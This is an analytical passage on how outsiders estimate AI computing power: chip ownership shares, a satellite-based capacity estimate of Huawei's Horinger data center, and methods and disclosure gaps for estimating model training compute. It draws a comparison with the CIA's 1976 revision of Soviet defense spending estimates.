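Assigning the chips to owners takes more judgment than counting them. Nvidia has said that its four or five largest customers account for about half of its data center revenue, but it does not give each one's share. Epoch AI uses financial analysts' estimates of the shares and compares them with the companies' reported investment. Analysts' figures for 2024 implied that Meta accounted for about 11 percent of Nvidia's data center revenue. If that share had stayed the same in 2025, Nvidia chips would have made up a shrinking part of Meta's investment during an AI building boom. Epoch AI found this implausible and raised its estimate of Meta's share to about 13 percent.

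They fairly describe the procedure as "an exercise in reconciliation". The customers' shares have to add up to what Nvidia disclosed, so raising one customer's share lowers another's. The total for the group is therefore more certain than the figure for any one customer. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and attributing some of Google's chips to Amazon instead would not change that total.

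The method does not model chips smuggled into mainland China, so it may understate Chinese holdings. For xAI, now part of SpaceX, the researchers had no sales evidence and estimated the number of chips from their own study of its data centers, so an error in that study appears in both datasets. Epoch AI says that when it infers the chips in a building, it uses only ownership figures that do not come from data centers.

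### One site in full: Huawei's Horinger campus

Huawei, China's largest designer of AI chips, has built one of the country's largest AI data centers at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, written for Epoch AI, Cottier and Bye (2026) combined both methods to estimate the data center's capacity.

The campus has three zones of nearly identical three-story buildings, but those in the north zone have far fewer cooling towers. AI servers typically use more than ten times as much power in the same space as average ones, so the north zone was judged unlikely to hold powerful AI chips and was left out of the estimate. The cooling model gives a total of 286 MW for the four apparently complete buildings in the other zones, two in the west and two in the south.

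Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* also uses satellite images to judge when the buildings began operating. One image shows what seems to be water vapor above a cooling tower. In others, the spinning fans have colored "ghosts" because the satellite records different colors at slightly different moments and the blades move in between. Based on this kind of evidence, Epoch AI estimates that the first building began operating in June 2025, the second in May 2026 and the third in August 2026. The fourth had shown no sign of operation, and Epoch AI expects it to start in December.

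A running building may still have empty racks, so Epoch AI multiplied the capacity of the three buildings in operation by 76 percent, the reported rack occupancy for the whole Horinger development zone, and got 170 MW.

Because the images don't show which chips were installed, Cottier and Bye inferred the likely types from estimates of Huawei's sales, assuming four months between sale and use. They estimated about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B. A 910C counts as about 0.76 H100e, so the 910Cs account for nearly all of the estimated total, which is 81,000 H100e with a 90 percent interval of 36,000 to 141,000.

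The next table changes one assumption at a time and leaves the others alone. The results are simple scalings of Epoch AI's figures.

| Assumption | Value used | Alternative | Resulting H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third building is running | Yes | No | 41,000 |
| Fourth building is running | No | Yes | 104,000 |
| Cooling capacity | Model estimate | 1.4 times lower or higher | 58,000 or 113,000 |
| Occupied racks | 76% | 50% or 100% | 53,000 or 107,000 |
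| Rate of one 910C | 0.76 H100e | 0.81 H100e, the top of Epoch AI's range | 86,000 |
| Type of chip | Huawei Ascend | As efficient as those at Colossus 2 | 200,000 |

The type of chip could change the result most, but it is also the assumption least likely to be wrong, since Huawei has strong reasons to use its own chips. The four-month lag puts some 910Bs in the first building, but the total would rise by only about 2 percent if that building held only 910Cs. The assumption that the third building is running is more worrying, because that building accounts for half of the total and the evidence that it is running is a finished exterior and moving fans in an August image. Moving fans suggest that the building is producing heat, but they don't show how many racks are full.

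Cottier and Bye check the result against Huawei's sales. Analysts' figures imply that Huawei had sold 907,000 910Cs by the end of March 2026, so Horinger would have taken about 11 percent of them. This shows only that the campus does not need more chips than exist, and a campus half or twice the size would look equally plausible.

The main comparison is with Colossus 2, SpaceX's newer site in Tennessee, which then had an estimated 1,112,000 H100e. Horinger has about 7 percent as much compute. If the figure for Colossus 2 is right, Horinger's interval runs from 3 to 13 percent, so Horinger is likely but not certain to have less than a tenth of the capacity. For the two sites to be equal, the estimates would have to be wrong by a combined factor of 14, and no assumption in the table is uncertain by nearly that much.

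The ratio also goes out of date quickly. A later version of Epoch AI's database lists Colossus 2 at 1,475,000 H100e, which lowers Horinger's share to 5.5 percent even though nothing at Horinger has changed.

Projections require still more assumptions. A fifth AI building was under construction in August 2026, and Epoch AI expects it to open in early 2028, based on how long earlier buildings took. The building would raise IT power from 216 to 351 MW (63 percent), but compute only from 104,000 to 141,000 H100e (36 percent). The chips Huawei plans to install there perform fewer 8-bit operations per watt, by Epoch AI's figures. Projecting compute from power alone would give about 169,000 H100e.

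### How much of the total the known sites account for

In November 2026, Epoch AI's database covered 96 data centers with a combined IT power capacity of 15.1 gigawatts, or 19.6 gigawatts including cooling and other overheads. Actual consumption is typically 60 to 80 percent of capacity because equipment sits idle or needs maintenance.

Epoch AI estimated that the database covered 46 percent of the AI compute in operation on 3 December 2026, with a 90 percent interval of 30 to 79 percent. It based the world total on its chip sales figures. A year earlier, the database covered 13 American sites with about 2.5 million H100e, or roughly 15 percent of the chips delivered by then, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*.

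For every H100e that the researchers have located, about 1.2 more remain unlocated, though the figure could be as low as 0.3 or as high as 2.3. Most of these are probably in ordinary buildings that nobody has yet examined. The database mostly leaves out sites that opened before 2024 and has thinner coverage outside the United States. It also misses many data centers below 100 MW, which attract little news coverage but could add up to a lot of compute. An undeclared site would fall in the same gap, and comparing totals could not distinguish it from the rest.

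The width of the interval matters as much as its middle. Errors in the site estimates and the sales estimates both affect the ratio. If every site estimate were too high by the same proportion, coverage would seem better than it is.

### What the images leave to inference

At a typical site, an outsider sees buildings, cooling units, generators and substations, but has to infer the power capacity, the type and number of chips, and the user. The user is often unknown even when the rest is clear, because cloud companies keep many rental agreements secret. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* names Google DeepMind as the site's user but marks the entry "speculative".

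Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued in late 2024 that satellite images are of limited use for tracking computing power, because the number, type and power consumption of the chips are hard to determine from them. The Federation of American Scientists study accepts that chips can't be seen from above, but holds that images are still good for verifying construction and roughly estimating capacity. The evidence from Horinger and Colossus supports both positions. The images showed which buildings existed and roughly how much power they could use, but the figures in H100e depended on sales data and reported occupancy.

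The Air Force analysts behind the bomber gap also started with a building and estimated what it could produce at full capacity. Cooling equipment is better evidence than floor space, because heat from running chips has to leave the building and a site can't run for long on more power than its cooling can handle. The floor space at the Fili plant set a much looser limit on the number of bombers.

A finished building can still be partly empty. Epoch AI estimates that each gigawatt of IT power costs about $38 billion, with $26 billion for servers and networks and $12 billion for land, buildings and utilities. A company can therefore complete the part that satellites see for about a third of the full price and install the chips when it can get them. The estimate for Horinger depends on an assumed occupancy of 76 percent, just as the estimate for Fili depended on an assumed number of shifts. The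 occupancy figure comes from a report about the surrounding zone, which is better than a guess, but nobody outside has measured it for the buildings themselves.

The Air Force also assumed a second bomber plant that the Soviets never built. Epoch AI avoids the equivalent mistake by counting future capacity only where construction has begun and completion looks likely. According to one report, Horinger could eventually have 50 buildings, but Epoch AI's projection to 2028 excludes the unconfirmed ones. Projects can still be delayed after construction begins, as when Microsoft paused the second phase of Fairwater in January 2025.

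Better sensors may help outside observers tell whether a finished data center is operating. Ordinary satellite images are better at tracking construction than operation, according to the Federation of American Scientists study, but thermal cameras could detect the heat leaving a data hall. The imaging company SatVu launched a satellite in March 2026 that can resolve thermal detail down to 3.5 meters, enough to distinguish one large building from the next. Photographs of the foundations taken during construction sometimes show how many rows of racks the owner plans to install.

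## Pricing Soviet weapons and the 1976 revision

By the 1970s American analysts could count many Soviet weapons and bases with the help of satellites, but the CIA had to estimate what each item cost. It mostly did this by estimating what the item would have cost to make in the United States and converting the result into rubles. In May 1976 the agency announced that much of this conversion had been wrong. It raised its estimate of 1975 Soviet defense spending by more than 60 percent, although its picture of the Soviet forces had hardly changed.

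### From a list of forces to a total

The building-block method started from a list of Soviet military programs and activities. The CIA's *Methods for Estimating the Costs of Soviet Defense Activities*, a memorandum on the procedures in use in December 1976, describes a computer program that held hundreds of them under 45 headings. For each program or activity, analysts entered a quantity, such as the number of missiles bought in a year or the number of men in a unit.

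Analysts had much better evidence for some quantities than for others. For construction, they had data on about 95 percent of missile sites, airfields and nuclear storage sites, but only 5 to 10 percent of naval facilities and 5 percent or less of ground forces facilities. For weapons, they preferred evidence of actual production. Where they had none, they used what they thought Soviet units required, or American practice.

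Analysts next estimated a dollar price, which was what it would cost to build the Soviet design with American technology, wages, materials and profit margins. In the rare cases when the United States had obtained an actual Soviet weapon, the CIA could hire cost analysts from American manufacturers to price it part by part. For most aircraft, missiles and ships, the agency used equations that related the cost of American weapons to characteristics such as weight, thrust and speed. Analysts put in the Soviet weapon's characteristics and often adjusted the result for differences in Soviet design. For some cheaper items, they used the price of the nearest American equivalent. A few of the pricing methods still in use in 1976 dated from 1959.

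Analysts then needed ruble prices. They used Soviet prices when they had them, but for most weapons they had to convert the dollar price:

ruble cost = number of units × dollar cost per unit × rubles per dollar

To estimate the last factor, they took Soviet goods whose ruble prices they knew, estimated what the same goods would cost in the United States, and calculated a ratio for each industry. They could not use an official exchange rate because it did not reflect what Soviet factories charged for particular goods. They had the least evidence for some of the most important weapons.

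| Item | Basis for the ruble-dollar ratio |
|---|---|
| Ships | A large sample of merchant ship prices from several Soviet shipyards |
| Aircraft, electronics, motor vehicles | Some Soviet prices |
| Missiles and space systems | A smaller sample of prices, and the ratio for electronics |
| Land arms and ammunition | The ratios for tanks and motor vehicles |

Suppose the Soviets bought 1,000 vehicles that would cost $200,000 each in the United States. The vehicles would cost 50 million rubles at 0.25 rubles per dollar and 100 million at 0.5. The dollar cost is $200 million either way, so checking the dollar figure or the vehicle count would not reveal an error of a factor of two in the ruble figure.

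Analysts estimated some spending without this conversion. They took many of the rates for military pay and upkeep from Soviet publications. They estimated construction in rubles, then converted it into dollars. They had no list of research and development activities to price, so they started from published Soviet figures for science and tried to separate the military part. The CIA had less confidence in this estimate than in any other.

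Analysts added everything up into a dollar total, for comparison with American spending, and a ruble total, for judging the defense burden and inferring Soviet planners' priorities. Spending on the same forces broke down very differently in the two currencies. Averaged over 1967 to 1976, operating costs, including soldiers' pay, made up over 65 percent of the dollar total but only about 40 percent of the ruble total. Weapons and construction made up about 25 percent in dollars and 40 percent in rubles.

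### The May 1976 revision

The table gives the figures before and after the revision, as Noren reports them. Spending is in constant 1970 prices.

| Estimate | A year earlier | May 1976 |
|---|---|---|
| Spending in 1970, billion rubles | 29 | 40–50 |
| Spending in 1975, billion rubles | 34 | 55–60 |
| Annual growth, 1970–75 | 3% | 4–5% |
| Defense burden | Under 8% | 11–13% |

The CIA attributed about 90 percent of the increase to "changes in our understanding of ruble prices and costs" and the rest to larger programs. For 1975 the increase was 21 to 26 billion rubles, so new price information accounted for roughly 19 to 23 billion. If the agency had revised only its view of the programs, its estimate would have risen from 34 billion to about 36 or 37 billion, a change few people outside the agency would have noticed.

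People at the time called this a doubling, but how well that fits the figures depends largely on what counts as defense. The CIA's *Estimated Soviet Defense Spending in Rubles* (1977) put 1976 spending at 52 to 57 billion rubles for what an American defense budget would include, and at 57 to 62 billion on the broader definition that the Soviets might have used. Under the American definition, the increase was close to a factor of two.

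*The CIA's Goof in Assessing the Soviets* (1977), an article in Business Week, breaks down the change for 1975 in billions of rubles:

| Category | Before | After | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research and development | 9.2 | 10.0 | 9% |
| Troop pay, food and personal equipment | 8.5 | 10.5 | 24% |
| Maintenance and operations | 4.3 | 11.0 | 156% |
| Weapons and construction | 5.5 | 21.0 | 282% |
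| Total | 27.5 | 52.5 | 91% |

The largest increases are in the categories that depended most on ruble-dollar ratios. Analysts generally used the same ratio for maintaining a weapon as for buying it, so an error in the ratio affected both estimates. Together, the last two categories account for 22.2 of the additional 25 billion rubles, or 89 percent. Pay and research, for which the agency had more direct Soviet figures, changed much less.

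The old prices had also given a misleading picture of Soviet policy. According to Business Week, earlier CIA figures showed the defense burden falling from about 12 percent in the mid-1950s to about 6 percent in the mid-1970s. The revised estimates showed it flat or declining slightly between 11 and 13 percent from 1970 to 1975, and the agency had not yet worked out consistent figures for earlier years.

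The revision also affected other estimates of the Soviet economy. The extra 25 billion rubles equaled nearly a quarter of analysts' earlier estimate of all Soviet capital investment. If more Soviet machinery was going to the military, less was left for civilian factories. Herbert Block, a State Department economist, expected the correction to lower estimates of Soviet economic growth by 0.5 to 1 percentage point.

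### What the CIA had learned

In its 1976 papers, the CIA referred only to "an unusually large body of new information". Business Week gave a more detailed account, based partly on unnamed officials. The magazine reported that by late 1974 or early 1975, critics outside the CIA and senior officials in rival agencies had collected evidence against the CIA's figures. They had secretly obtained costs for some military items, including ships, that did not match the CIA's. Soviet weapons that Israel captured in the 1973 war were also more sophisticated than expected.

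Then an analyst from the CIA and one from the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), the Pentagon's intelligence agency, got permission to look for classified Soviet assessments of Soviet defense costs. According to the article, they found proof that the CIA's total for 1970 was about half the correct figure. One analyst doubted that the agency "could ever have caught this by economic analysis".

That is plausible because the prices were so old. Business Week reported that the last full compilation of Soviet civilian prices used for the ratios dated from a 1955 price reform, and that analysts had updated it since then with estimated price trends. A ratio that was correct in 1955 but half the correct value by 1975 would have drifted by only about 3.5 percent a year, which an analyst could easily have missed when making the annual update.

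The CIA attributed the revision to Soviet arms factories being less efficient than it had believed. Edward Proctor, who had worked on the bomber and missile estimates in the 1950s and was now the agency's deputy director for intelligence, told Congress that Soviet military production was "about half as efficient as we thought". This meant that a dollar's worth of weapons took about twice as many rubles to make as the agency had assumed.

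Business Week objected that this could explain a doubling of the cost of weapons but not the near-quadrupling in its table. This is a good objection, but it may combine two changes. The article also reports that, before the secret Soviet figures arrived, a joint CIA-DIA task force had already doubled the estimated share of spending on weapons, from about 20 to 40 percent, and cut other items to keep the total about the same. Forty percent of 27.5 billion rubles is 11 billion, and going from 11 to 21 billion is close to the doubling that Proctor described. On this reading, his explanation accounts for the 1976 change but not the task force's earlier one, which Business Week suspected reflected a higher estimate of the number or quality of Soviet weapons.

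The table doesn't support the magazine's other suspicion, that the CIA had simply doubled every figure to match the two analysts' total, since research rose by 9 percent and maintenance by 156 percent. But the agency seems to have been less sure of the parts than of the total. At the time of the article it thought weapons and construction took about 40 percent of Soviet defense spending in the 1970s, and by December 1977 it had raised that share to about half.

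### Why the two currencies disagree

Even perfect prices would not have given a single answer to the question of which country made the larger effort. Economists call this the index-number problem. Take two countries, one with many soldiers and the other with more missiles:

| | Soldiers | Missiles | Total if each costs 2 | Total if soldiers cost 1 and missiles 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 4 | 1 | 8 + 2 = 10 | 4 + 4 = 8 |
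| Country B | 1 | 2 | 2 + 4 = 6 | 1 + 8 = 9 |

A's forces are 67 percent larger than B's at the first set of prices and 11 percent smaller at the second. The counts are correct, and each set of prices may be accurate for the country it comes from.

The direction of the disagreement is predictable, because a comparison at one country's prices tends to exaggerate the other country's effort. Countries tend to use more of what is cheap for them. If soldiers are cheap relative to missiles in A, A will probably have a lot of soldiers, and pricing them at B's higher wages makes A's forces look expensive. Likewise, pricing B's missiles at A's higher relative prices makes B's forces look expensive.

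The CIA acknowledged this openly in *A Dollar Cost Comparison of Soviet and US Defense Activities, 1966-76* (1977). It estimated that Soviet activities in 1976 cost about $118 billion, roughly 40 percent more than the $84 billion for the United States. Measured in rubles, the Soviet effort was about 25 percent larger. Unlike in the example, the ranking was the same in both currencies, and the CIA concluded that the Soviet effort really was larger.

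The agency thought its dollar total was unlikely to be wrong by more than 15 percent, though it called this judgment subjective. Applied to the $118 billion, that margin gives a Soviet lead of 19 to 61 percent. The margin covers uncertainty about Soviet forces and their cost in dollars, but not the choice of currency, because that choice is not an error that better intelligence would have removed.

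The choice of prices can change growth rates too. From 1970 to 1976 the CIA's dollar estimate for the Soviet Union grew by about 2.6 percent a year, while its ruble estimate grew by 4 to 5 percent. Research was the fastest-growing part of the dollar series, and it had about twice as much weight in rubles as in dollars, which probably explains some of the gap.

### The case that dollar costing exaggerated the Soviet effort

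Franklyn Holzman, an economist at Tufts University, was a leading critic of the dollar comparisons. He argued that they overstated the Soviet effort and that the CIA's rough ruble calculation corrected too little of the bias.

Pay was the clearest example. The Soviet Union relied on poorly paid conscripts, but the dollar estimate priced them as if they earned what American volunteers did. When the United States ended the draft and raised military pay, the estimated cost of Soviet soldiers rose too. The CIA calculated that using American pay rates from 1968, before the volunteer force, would have cut the Soviet lead in total costs for 1976 by about a quarter, from about 40 to 30 percent.

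The CIA could reasonably reply that pay did not create the Soviet lead in 1976, since the Soviet total was still almost 30 percent above the American one without military personnel costs. That reply does not hold for the whole period from 1966 to 1976. The two countries spent about the same over those years when personnel costs are included, but the United States spent about 10 percent more when they are left out.

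Holzman also pointed out that a proper ruble comparison has to include what it would have cost the Soviet Union to build advanced American weapons. For some of them, the cost would have been enormous. The more realistic those prices are, the larger the American effort looks in rubles.

*CIA Estimates of Soviet Military Expenditure* (Becker 1980), a statement for a House of Representatives subcommittee, took up the same problem. Becker, an economist at the research organization RAND, thought that a more detailed ruble calculation would probably shrink the Soviet lead further, though nobody could tell how far without doing it. The CIA's excuse for not doing it was that Soviet industry could not make some American equipment, whose ruble price would therefore be infinite. Becker doubted that there was much equipment like this, and suggested pricing close substitutes or leaving the items out of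 both totals. He also saw little demand for the work in Washington. The Air Force's intelligence chief had written in 1976 that spending in rubles was "rather meaningless to us, since we don't spend rubles".

Other critics wanted the CIA to price an American weapon that performed as well as the Soviet one, rather than a copy of the Soviet design. Becker replied that performance has several dimensions. If one tank is faster and the other better protected, the analyst has to decide how much speed is worth how much armor, and the comparison depends on that judgment as well as on prices.

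Holzman was right about the direction of the bias, and the CIA did not deny it. It is unclear from the evidence whether a full ruble comparison would have removed the Soviet lead. To do so, the comparison would have had to lower the ratio of Soviet to American effort by a fifth, from 1.25 to 1.0.

### The case that the CIA still understated it

William Lee and Steven Rosefielde thought the CIA had not raised its figures enough. Lee had worked at the agency for 11 years before becoming an independent consultant, and Rosefielde was a professor of Soviet economics at the University of North Carolina. *The CIA's Goof in Assessing the Soviets* quotes both and describes several ways the figures might still have been too low.

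Lee argued that the CIA had underestimated what Soviet weapons would cost to make in the United States, and he called this "undoubtedly a major part" of the error. Such an underestimate would also lower the ruble figures, which started from dollar prices, and make the dollar comparison too favorable to the United States. Lee preferred to start from Soviet statistics on machinery. He subtracted the machinery that went to civilian uses from total output and attributed the remainder largely to weapons. Some experts, according to the article, believed that the defense burden had risen steadily, from 8 or 9 percent in 1960 to 14 or 15 percent in 1975.

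Rosefielde doubted the CIA's account of its error. Some agency officials held that the error was concentrated in high-technology weapons and had grown as the Soviets fell further behind in efficiency. Rosefielde agreed that the error was especially bad for advanced weapons, but thought technology left much of it unexplained, and he saw no evidence that the American efficiency advantage was growing. If inefficiency did not fully explain the error, the weapons might be better than the CIA believed. For example, the agency discovered only after the 1973 war that Soviet armored vehicles had for years carried costly ventilation systems to protect the crew against nuclear, chemical and biological contamination. An estimate that leaves out such equipment is too low in both rubles and dollars.

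The Soviets might also have built more weapons than the CIA had counted. Most experts thought this unlikely. Rosefielde emphasized quality more, but he did not know why others were "so sure they're right on the number of weapons".

The DIA's director, Lieutenant General Samuel Wilson, also declined to endorse the CIA's emphasis on inefficiency. The disagreement mattered because the revision meant that the same forces were a heavier burden on the Soviet economy, and if the reason was better weapons rather than wasteful factories, the forces were also more dangerous.

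Becker responded cautiously to the charge that the agency was still underestimating. He thought some undercounting was likely because satellites could not observe production inside factories, but he found little evidence that it was large, and pricing errors in the other direction might offset it. He saw no reason for the prices to be systematically too low unless the agency's figures for 1970, the base year, were still wrong. He considered Lee's kind of calculation a valuable check on the total but not a replacement for the building-block method, because it had estimation problems of its own and could not show which missions or services the money went to.

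This is a better answer on the number of weapons than on their quality, since counting more tanks would not have revealed the ventilation systems inside them. The 1976 correction also did not guarantee that later figures would be right. In 1983 the CIA revised its view of Soviet spending again, this time because growth had slowed. Moscow later released its own figures, which gave outsiders another set of totals to argue about.

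### A good count with a bad conversion factor

The revision damaged the reputation of all the CIA's defense estimates, even the parts it hardly changed. Noren recounts that a senior Pentagon official, David Chu, later told a panel of outside experts about growing distrust of the spending figures, especially those expressed as a share of Soviet output. A Senate staff member told the same panel that large shifts like the one in 1976 troubled the senators on his committee. Noren regrets that confidence fell just as better technical intelligence was improving the CIA's knowledge of Soviet forces and weapons.

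The critics had some reason to lump the counts and the conversion ratios together, since they could not inspect the secret data behind either. But a conversion ratio can be wrong by a factor of two even when the count is good, and improving the count will not reveal the mistake. Comparing tanks, artillery and trucks with one another won't reveal it either if the same bad ratio applies to all of them.

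A total someone else had calculated from different evidence exposed the CIA's error. Becker wanted the agency to keep making such checks from Soviet budget and production statistics. He also warned in 1980 that its 1970 prices were already a decade out of date.

Estimates of AI compute that convert spending into chips have the same weak point. If the assumed rental price is half the true one, the estimated chip count will be twice the true number. The index-number problem also applies, because companies use different mixes of chips. Which company ranks first can depend on whether the estimator weights chips by peak computing rate or by memory.

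## Estimating the compute used to train a model

Compute thresholds apply to individual models, so an estimator has to work out how much computation went into one model, not just how many chips a company has. When the developer hasn't published a figure, Epoch AI's researchers count the operations that training requires, multiply the chips' running time by their speed, or work backward from the finished model's test scores. All three methods have become harder to apply, because the leading labs withhold the necessary details and because training has changed.

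### Counting operations

A language model contains a large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters. It reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. For each token, a typical parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, or 2 FLOP. During training the computer must also work out how to adjust the parameters, which costs about twice as much again. That makes 6 FLOP for each parameter and token:

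training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

If the developer trains the model on the same text twice, the tokens in that text count twice. Epoch AI estimates that training the 405-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.1 took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. That corresponds to about 15.6 trillion tokens under the formula.

The formula is a shortcut, and Epoch AI's documentation includes a case where it overestimates the compute. Epoch AI counted the operations layer by layer for the model in *Attention Is All You Need*, the 2017 paper that introduced the design behind today's language models. It counted 3.1 × 10^8 FLOP to read one token, tripled that for training, and multiplied by 7.5 billion tokens to get 7.0 × 10^18 FLOP. The shortcut gives 9.5 × 10^18, about 36 percent more. Most of the gap comes from about 62 million of the model's 210 million parameters, which are in tables that the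 model looks up without doing any arithmetic. Such tables make up a much smaller part of a large modern model.

Estimators can make a larger mistake with mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some of their parameters. The formula should include only these active parameters. If a model has eight times as many parameters as it uses for any one token, entering the total makes the estimate eight times too high.

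Epoch's researchers prefer this method when they have the parameter and token counts, because it doesn't depend on which chips the developer used or how busy the chips were. Anyone can download an open-weight model and read its parameter count, so only the number of tokens may be missing. For a closed model, which customers can use only through the developer's service, both numbers are usually secret.

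### Counting chip time

The second method is the one that Epoch AI applied to ImageGPT:

training compute = chips × time × peak rate × utilization

Suppose a lab trains a model on 100,000 H100s for 90 days, or 7.78 million seconds. An H100's peak rate is about 10^15 FLOP/s when it works with 16-bit numbers. At 40 percent utilization, the total is

100,000 × 7.78 × 10^6 × 10^15 × 0.4 ≈ 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP

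The table changes one assumption at a time, and then all of them together.

| Assumption | Value used | Alternative | Resulting FLOP, × 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | 90 days | 60 or 120 days | 2.1 or 4.1 |
| Utilization | 40% | 30% or 50% | 2.3 or 3.9 |
| Number format | 16-bit | 8-bit, at twice the peak rate | 6.2 |
| Share of the cluster | All | Half | 1.6 |
| All four together | As above | Lowest or highest | 0.8 or 10.4 |

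Even with a perfect chip count, an outsider's highest estimate of training compute would be 13 times the lowest. The extremes are unlikely, but changing the assumed number format alone doubles the estimate.

Satellite images don't help much with any of these. They may show when a building started running, but not when a training run inside it began or ended. In a study of how long training takes, Epoch AI found only 38 suitable models released since 2020 with an estimated duration. The share of the cluster a run used is just as hard to establish. *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* (Lee, 2025) gives the number of such runs the site could complete in a month, so the same building could have produced one very large model that month or 20 smaller ones. A company-wide chip total is consistent with even more possibilities.

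The number format affects an estimate from chip time, because chips do more operations per second with shorter numbers. It doesn't affect an estimate from parameters and tokens, because Epoch AI counts an 8-bit operation the same as a 16-bit one. MedBERT, a small medical model, was trained on one V100 chip for one week, according to its developers. They didn't report the format or whether they had used the chip's fast matrix circuits, so the compute is uncertain by a factor of four even though the hardware is known exactly.

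Epoch AI calls the training run for Grok 4, which xAI released in 2025, the largest known. It estimates that the run used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP and took 246 million H100-hours. H100s running at their 16-bit peak for that long would perform 8.8 × 10^26 operations, so the two estimates imply a utilization of 57 percent, above the usual 30 to 50 percent. If xAI used 8-bit numbers throughout, the implied utilization falls to 29 percent. Both estimates depend largely on company statements that the researchers describe as "often vague", so the mismatch may come from the hours, the FLOP or both.

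Sometimes a developer discloses only what training cost, so the estimator must first convert money into chip time. Anthropic indicated that Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost "a few tens of millions of dollars" to train. From this, Epoch AI inferred that training used between 1.1 × 10^25 and 1.0 × 10^26 FLOP, a ninefold range.

### Working backward from test scores

If neither the model's size nor its hardware is known, its performance still gives a rough indication of its training compute, since models trained with more compute tend to score higher on benchmarks (standard tests). For each benchmark, the researchers fit an S-shaped curve relating score to compute, using models whose training compute is known. They then read off the compute that corresponds to the model's score on each curve and take the median of these estimates.

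To test the method, Epoch AI left out models whose compute was known and estimated their compute from the remaining models. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90 percent range of 1.1 to 5.0. The estimate for Qwen-2 was 3.4 × 10^24 FLOP, close to the true 3.0 × 10^24, but the estimate for DeepSeek-v2 was 4.6 times the true figure. Qwen-2.5 72B was estimated at 1.5 × 10^25, above the European Union's threshold, when its true compute was 7.9 × 10^24, below it. The test probably overstates the method's accuracy, because all the models named in it are open-weight and the method is mainly used for closed ones.

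Training methods improve, so a newer model can match an older one's score with less compute. Curves fitted to older models will then overestimate the newer model's compute. For this reason, the researchers did not give a specific estimate for Gemini 2.0 Pro, although they believed it was trained with more than 10^25 FLOP.

They also gave no number to "reasoning" models such as OpenAI's o1 and o3, which do much of their work while answering. This raises their scores without any increase in training compute. Pretraining figures that Anthropic published in December 2026 support this caution. Pretraining is the first and traditionally largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, and its "loss" measures how poorly the model predicts. According to oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news report on the figures, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss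 but scored 130, 133 and 140 on a capability index. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 (0.876 against 0.902) but also a lower score (137 against 149). Anyone judging from the scores alone would have guessed that o3 had the more intensive pretraining.

Benchmark estimates are also useless for studying how much compute improves performance, because making them requires assuming an answer. Epoch AI therefore advises leaving them out of such studies.

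### The confidence bands

Epoch AI gives each record one of three confidence labels, each intended to represent a 90 percent interval. The third column shows the interval for each label when the estimate is 10^26 FLOP.

| Label | Error factor | Range for an estimate of 10^26 | Typical evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | 3 | 3.3 × 10^25 to 3 × 10^26 | Full details, or only the utilization missing |
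| Likely | 10 | 10^25 to 10^27 | A further detail missing, such as the number format |
| Speculative | 31 | 3.2 × 10^24 to 3.1 × 10^27 | Plausible ranges for both hardware and training time |

Epoch AI explains that a speculative estimate can come from a leak, or from a developer's remark that training took "months" or used "trillions" of data points. Labels such as "speculative" are judgments about which details are missing. Each label covers a model's parameters, dataset size and compute, and reflects whichever is least certain, so the compute figure may be more certain than its label suggests.

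The documentation gives GPT-4 as an example of a speculative estimate. OpenAI released it in 2023 without disclosing its size or hardware, so the researchers used secondhand reports to work out roughly what chips OpenAI had used and for how long, and arrived at 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP. A factor of 31 either way would give a range from 6.8 × 10^23 to 6.5 × 10^26. The top of that range is above the estimate for Grok 4, which is implausible for a model released two years earlier, so the label is best read as a warning that the evidence is weak rather than as a literal error range.

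Other estimates have used GPT-4 as a reference point. Inflection reported that its Inflection-2.5 used 40 percent of GPT-4's compute, which would be 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP if GPT-4 used 2.1 × 10^25. But Inflection had reported 1.0 × 10^25 for the weaker Inflection-2, so Epoch AI assumed that the newer model had used at least as much. If that assumption and the 40 percent are both right, GPT-4 used at least 2.5 × 10^25. The two figures for GPT-4 are reassuringly close, although nobody outside the companies knows what Inflection based its 40 percent on.

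### How many models have a figure

In mid-2025, Epoch AI listed 33 models that it believed had been trained with at least 10^25 FLOP. Only one figure, for Inflection-2, came directly from the developer. Epoch estimated the compute for 24 others and could give no number for the remaining eight, which included o1, o3, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. It could not rule out that another 22 models had also reached 10^25 FLOP.

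By August 2026 there was less information about the newest closed models. In *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, Costa (2026) looked for published or estimated training compute for 62 selected systems.

| Type of model | With a figure or estimate | With neither |
|---|---|---|
| Closed | 8 | 19 |
| Open-weight | 35 | 0 |

The 19 include every closed model from 2026 in the sample. Costa selected systems partly for a planned study of compute and capability, which may partly explain why every open-weight model has a figure. The selection is less likely to explain why none of the closed models from 2026 has one.

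A check of the leading models in December gave much the same result. *AI leaders say they want to be transparent* (Ritchie, 2026) found that no developer had directly reported the compute for any of them, and that almost none from the past year had even an outside estimate. About half the models Ritchie and her colleagues wanted to chart were missing.

Open-weight developers don't document compute thoroughly either. *What Carries Forward?* (Islam and Zaman, 2026) examined the documents for 41 releases of open models and found that only two fully met its requirements for reporting the compute of the final training run. Comparing each release with the one before it, the paper counted six gains in compute disclosure and ten losses. Even OLMo, an unusually open project, met the requirement for its second version but not its third. The standard is strict, and some developers who failed it had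 published chip-hours or a compute budget. But 37 of the 41 releases met the requirement for reporting the size of the training data. With the parameters public, that is usually enough to apply the formula, so outsiders can make a good estimate even if the developer has never published a FLOP figure.

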